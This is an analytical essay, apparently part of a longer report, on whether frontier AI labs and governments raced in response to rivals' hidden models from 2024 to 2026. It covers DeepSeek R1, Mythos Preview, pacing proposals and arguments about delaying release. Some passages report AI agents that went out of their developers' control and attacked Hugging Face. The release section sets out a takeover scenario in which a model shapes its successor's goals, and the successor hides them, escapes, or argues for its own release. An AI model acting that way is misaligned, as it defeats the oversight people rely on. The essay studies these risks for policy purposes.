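In 2024, Eric Schmidt and other prominent Americans thought Chinese developers were years behind. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones, and let anyone download its weights. The following Monday, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell about 17%, cutting its market value by almost $600 billion. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry.

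Much of the information was already public. DeepSeek had previewed an early version of R1 in November 2024. In December it had published V3, the base model for R1, and put the cost of the training run at about $5.6 million, the figure that alarmed investors a month later.

In a January 2025 essay, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that DeepSeek's V3 model was roughly in line with the existing trend. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of capability was falling about fourfold each year, and that V3 came close to the performance of American models seven to ten months older. On that trend, V3 should have cost between 2.2 and 3.2 times less than those models. Amodei's company competes with DeepSeek and he was arguing for tighter controls on chip exports, so he had reasons to play down DeepSeek's achievement. But costs had been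 falling for years, and an observer who extended the trend would have been less surprised.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to R1 on X by saying that the company would "pull up some releases". This was an unusually plain promise to speed up because of a rival, but it is hard to identify a release that OpenAI brought forward. The company released o3-mini on 31 January, but Altman had said two weeks earlier, before R1 came out, that it would arrive in a couple of weeks.

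The big American spending plans aren't clear evidence of a response either. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres, the day after R1's release, which was too soon for it to be a reaction. Calls for a national race also predated R1, though R1 gave people who wanted one a new argument. In its 2024 report, a US government commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), as Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) notes in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*.

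R1 is a better example of a near tie than of a hidden lead. Americans learned from R1 that a rival was closer than they had thought, and in the formal models that discovery alone makes a leader take more risks.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, scored higher than the trend across the company's public models implied, even allowing for a release lag. Competitors therefore learned that Anthropic's unreleased models were further ahead of its public ones than they had reason to expect, although the leak in March had given them twelve days' warning.

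OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 sixteen days after the announcement, so it can't have trained the model in response. It also gave a cybersecurity version only to selected organisations, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview. Although this looks like OpenAI copying Anthropic's caution, it might have made the same choice anyway, since it had already launched GPT-5.3-Codex without API access in February because of safety concerns.

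Google could test some of Mythos Preview's capabilities because it was a partner in Anthropic's programme. After missing its June date for Gemini 3.5 Pro, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon for selected cybersecurity partners only. It may have been following Anthropic's example, or it may not have had a model ready to sell.

The US government responded mainly by restricting American models, with its June measures on GPT-5.6, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. None of these measures required companies to develop models faster. But the ban on foreign users of Anthropic's models was a form of export control, and a government that mainly wanted to preserve its lead over China might also have imposed it. The ban also covered citizens of allied countries. Because Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, allied governments saw that they could lose access overnight, which gave them a reason to want their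 own models.

Chinese developers carried on much as before. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April, the month Mythos was announced, and K2.7 was available by June and K3 by September. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports that many users were moving from expensive frontier models to cheaper ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and a low-cost setting of Kimi K3. A company that wins customers on price has less need to respond directly to Mythos. It would also have planned its spring releases before April.

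In June, Anthropic and OpenAI both called for international oversight. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* describes a post by Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published about a week after a similar statement from Anthropic. They wanted an international organisation that would make it possible to slow frontier development when necessary. Neither company offered to slow down on its own.

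### The employees' letter and Amodei's plan

On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Amodei, Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" (quoted by SmarterX) for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

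The attack on Hugging Face earlier that month probably strengthened an existing demand, since both companies had called for an international body in June, before the attack. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause training. Leo Gao, an OpenAI technical staff member who signed the letter, compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

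Altman was also frightened by his own company's models. In the worst-case argument, the danger comes from what a rival might have, but a developer that has just lost control of its own agents has a reason to slow down regardless of what its rivals are hiding.

Launches continued despite the concern, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Within days, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported a debate inside the company over how fast the race could safely go. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in his essay "An Alien Mind" that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, he expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

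Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. He believed AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that a swarm of agents as badly aligned as those in the Hugging Face attack, but more capable, could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He thought a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when researchers could not learn much about these dangers from such weak models, but that by 2026 an extra year or two would let them study the problems in working systems.

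Outsiders couldn't easily check the first reason, because the best evidence was inside the companies. Anthropic's own capability index had shown a one-time jump with Mythos Preview, then about the same slope as before. The acceleration might have been too recent to appear in the index, or mainly in research ability, which the index may not measure.

Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law made such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei said the steps didn't have to happen strictly in that order.

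The evaluators matter most for hidden models. In the formal model with a deployment lag, a firm can promise to slow down and then build a secret lead until its next launch. An evaluator inside the company could notice this much sooner. That would make cheating less rewarding, but only if the evaluator told someone outside and rivals trusted the report.

Altman said he agreed with Amodei, and Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also expressed support. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that OpenAI also promised to admit independent evaluators. This is the clearest example in 2026 of one company copying another's caution, since OpenAI adopted a specific measure soon after Anthropic, its main rival. OpenAI may also have wanted to avoid stricter regulation. The agreement did not visibly slow launches, as both companies announced more powerful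 models ten days after the essay.

### Washington and Beijing

Trump refused to slow down. Alberto quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins", which would be a reason to race even if Trump could see the capabilities of every Chinese model. In the terms of the formal models, he was describing a race with high stakes and a single winner.

His administration did accept some joint measures. In late September, Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes the accord as a commitment by the companies to police their own models. The accord did not limit the pace of AI development.

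Chinese state media read the pacing plan as an attack. China Daily, quoted by Tom's Hardware, said the plan aimed to blunt China's progress, win favourable policies in America and keep investors interested. It compared the plan to a club that had drafted its membership rules before announcing the guest list. The Global Times, quoted by Alberto, accused the plan's supporters of using technological barriers to protect American dominance.

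They had some grounds for this. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that Amodei also wanted to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, protect models from theft and prevent unauthorised distillation. A leader can slow down more safely if its rival can't catch up, so these measures support the slowdown from Amodei's position, but to Beijing they look like its purpose. Jervis described the same misunderstanding over arms.

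After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Beijing calls the dialogue the China-U.S. AI Dialogue, and the next exchange was due by November. China Daily attacked Amodei's plan but supported the dialogue, arguing that the two countries should cooperate where neither could manage the consequences alone.

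A hotline for incidents would reveal only part of what each side is hiding. A government that reported an accident would reveal that a model exists and can do at least that much damage, but it would not call about a strong model that behaved well. The hotline could still keep a government from mistaking an accident caused by a rival's AI agents for a deliberate attack.

### OpenAI's figures and Anthropic's delay

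OpenAI chose to show competitors where it stood by publishing its pretraining figures on 22 November. Pachocki proposed that developers agree not to go below a certain log-perplexity until they could understand and monitor their models better. He expected AI to help produce fundamental advances in training methods as early as 2027, according to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026).

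OpenAI's perplexity figures gave rivals some information about models they couldn't yet use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the figures barely changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved greatly up to GPT-6.2. There was a further gap between GPT-6.2 and the next internal model. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) adds that OpenAI expected more transformative abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70. OpenAI's models had gone from 0.91 to 0.76 since GPT-4, which by this measure is about 65% to 71% of the distance from GPT-4 to the predicted range.

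Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Toby Ord worried that the curve's shape might be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, Microsoft's AI chief said different labs' scores were not directly comparable, and Google DeepMind researchers objected that a low score did not prove accuracy. Pachocki did not say what the first limit would be or give a date.

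Publishing would have been an odd decision if OpenAI had been planning against the worst case, because in the worst-case argument a frightened competitor reveals less. OpenAI said the need for common safety measures outweighed the help that publishing gave its rivals. It may also have had a self-interested motive, because a common ceiling on capability would stop competitors from overtaking whoever reached it first.

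No other developer had publicly accepted the proposal when The Vanguard USA reported on it. At the end of November, Mowshowitz was still urging Anthropic and Google to publish equivalent figures.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, which gave it six more weeks for staffing and technical changes. Scripps News reports that the company also paused the general release of new frontier models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, adds that the company would wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the training delay.

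Anthropic's delay was probably not a response to OpenAI's figures. An Anthropic spokesperson had mentioned a delay to a recent model's pretraining in Mills's 24 November article, published two days after OpenAI's disclosure. If it was the same delay, Anthropic had presumably decided on it before the disclosure. OpenAI's pause in training in September was a more likely influence, although Anthropic's security problems were reason enough for a delay.

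The delay is better evidence of caution than an essay because it costs money. Amodei described the setbacks as costly, and Anthropic had sold shares to the public less than two weeks earlier. At 15 ECI points a year, six weeks of progress is about 1.7 points, and 14 days is about 0.6. Losing that much matters little to a developer with a comfortable lead but a lot to one in a near tie, and a rival couldn't tell from the announcement which position Anthropic was in.

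Later the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own essay. According to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they wanted AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent their systems could become, with safeguards in place before each increase. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still opposed a complete stop, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

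### What made anyone hurry?

The table sorts the main reactions. It includes the attack on Hugging Face because accidents can disclose models too.

| Reaction | Examples | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | Altman's promise after R1; OpenAI's code red after Gemini 3 | Launches already planned; lost customers |
| Imitation of caution | OpenAI's restricted cybersecurity model; its promise to admit evaluators | Its own safety concerns; pressure from regulators |
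| Calls for joint limits | June proposals for an international body; the employees' letter; the September and November essays | Accidents with their own models; the wish to protect a lead |
| No visible change | Chinese open releases after Mythos Preview; American launches after the September essay | Launches planned months ahead |

Both examples of acceleration followed models that competitors could test. The restricted Mythos Preview is associated more with caution, and the Hugging Face attack with calls for limits. This pattern is the opposite of what one would expect from the worst-case argument, but it may be misleading. An executive can easily tell staff to beat a product that customers already praise, whereas outsiders might never hear about it if the executive hurried because of a rumour.

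The most direct evidence for worst-case racing would be a decision-maker citing a rival's hidden models as a reason to speed up. None of the statements above is an example. Trump cited the prize, Altman cited a released model, and Amodei cited authoritarian states in general without claiming they were secretly ahead.

Three days after R1's release, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips that it couldn't discuss because of export controls. He also said the United States would need a huge amount of computing capacity. Wang was describing hidden resources rather than hidden capabilities. If he was right, R1 was less impressive than it seemed, because DeepSeek had needed more chips than it admitted. His company also sold data to American AI developers, who stood to benefit from a national AI effort.

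The other case is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which it reportedly started after hearing that others, including an Anthropic mathematician, were close to a solution. Here a competitor did hurry because of a rival's unpublished work. But the rumour was apparently accurate, so OpenAI could act on it without assuming the worst.

When Anthropic disclosed Model 2 in August, an AI analyst who posts as ChrisGPT told Axios that if Anthropic alone declined to pause internally, it would most likely reach AGI first. A rival executive who believed this would have a strong reason not to slow down.

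### Should developers delay public release?

If hidden models make rivals and governments misjudge one another, one remedy is to release the models sooner. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures, describes a leading company whose public models fall months behind its internal ones. In the scenario, only that company and a few senior officials see AI research accelerate, so nobody else acts in time. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a post on the group's notes blog, argues that developers should not delay public release unless they also slow development and internal use.

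The argument is that an AI takeover might begin when a company uses a model internally to automate its research and that model builds a stronger successor. Although the successor may be able to seize power only once it is in wide use, delaying public release for safety checks puts the safeguard too late, because the first model has already shaped the successor's goals. By the time anyone tests the successor, it may be able to hide those goals, escape, or help win the political argument over its own release. Delaying release also keeps the strongest AI in few hands and leaves outsiders less able to understand or use it.

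According to the post, faster AI research is plausibly the biggest disadvantage of release, because competitors can use a public model for their own research or distil it. This shortens the time before dangerous systems arrive and reduces the leader's lead. Release may also help people who want to make biological weapons or launch cyberattacks, at least in the short term. The post tentatively concludes that the benefits outweigh these disadvantages, and that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it.

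The release of R1 supports both sides. It corrected a serious underestimate of Chinese AI, which DeepSeek's earlier technical report had not done. It also helped competitors directly, because DeepSeek published the weights, an account of its methods and six smaller models distilled from R1. Most American companies give away much less when they release a model, because customers can use it only through the company's own servers. Competitors can still distill these models, as Anthropic's complaint about Chinese developers shows.

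Mythos Preview is the best case for a short delay. Many of the software flaws it had found were still unpatched when Anthropic announced it. In the 63 days before Fable 5 gave the public comparable access, Anthropic gave or promised the restricted model to about 200 organisations. Those defenders would have had no head start if attackers had received it on the same day. The post argues that limited access of this kind is a poor substitute for release, because the public doesn't learn what the model can do. That seems right about rivals, whose estimates of the model's abilities varied widely, but it gives too little weight to the time defenders gained to patch flaws.

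Public access also exposed a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards within three days. An internal model would not have had the same outside scrutiny. The government responded by restricting access, so releasing a model doesn't guarantee that it will stay public.

The attack on Hugging Face is a strong argument against relying on delayed release, because unreleased models carried it out and no check before a public launch could have prevented it. It doesn't show that releasing those models would have been safe. It supports controls on internal use, which people who want faster or slower release could both accept. Amodei's November proposals move in this direction by extending risk assessments to models that companies use only internally, Scripps News reports.

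These cases can't show whether hidden models concentrate power. The measured gaps have ranged from a few weeks to about six months of progress, and no company is known to have used such a gap to dominate its rivals or a government. The argument is mainly about what would happen if AI research became largely automated and the gap grew much wider.

Releasing a model earlier lets competitors already in the race test it, which makes exaggerated fears less likely. But it also helps them catch up and shows everyone how close they are, and a visible near tie is the most dangerous situation in the formal models. Earlier release is therefore a better remedy when rivals overestimate a modest lead than when they are right to think the race is close.

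Anthropic's November policy partly follows the post's advice, since it slows development as well as release. But the two delays may not match. If releases paused for six months while internal progress fell only six weeks behind schedule, the gap between internal and released models would still grow by about 20 weeks of progress, or 5.8 ECI points at the usual rate. The 14-day wait before research use does little to change this. The post favors releasing a model able to automate AI research before using it for that purpose. Anthropic's rule lets the company start after two weeks, even if nobody outside has seen the model.
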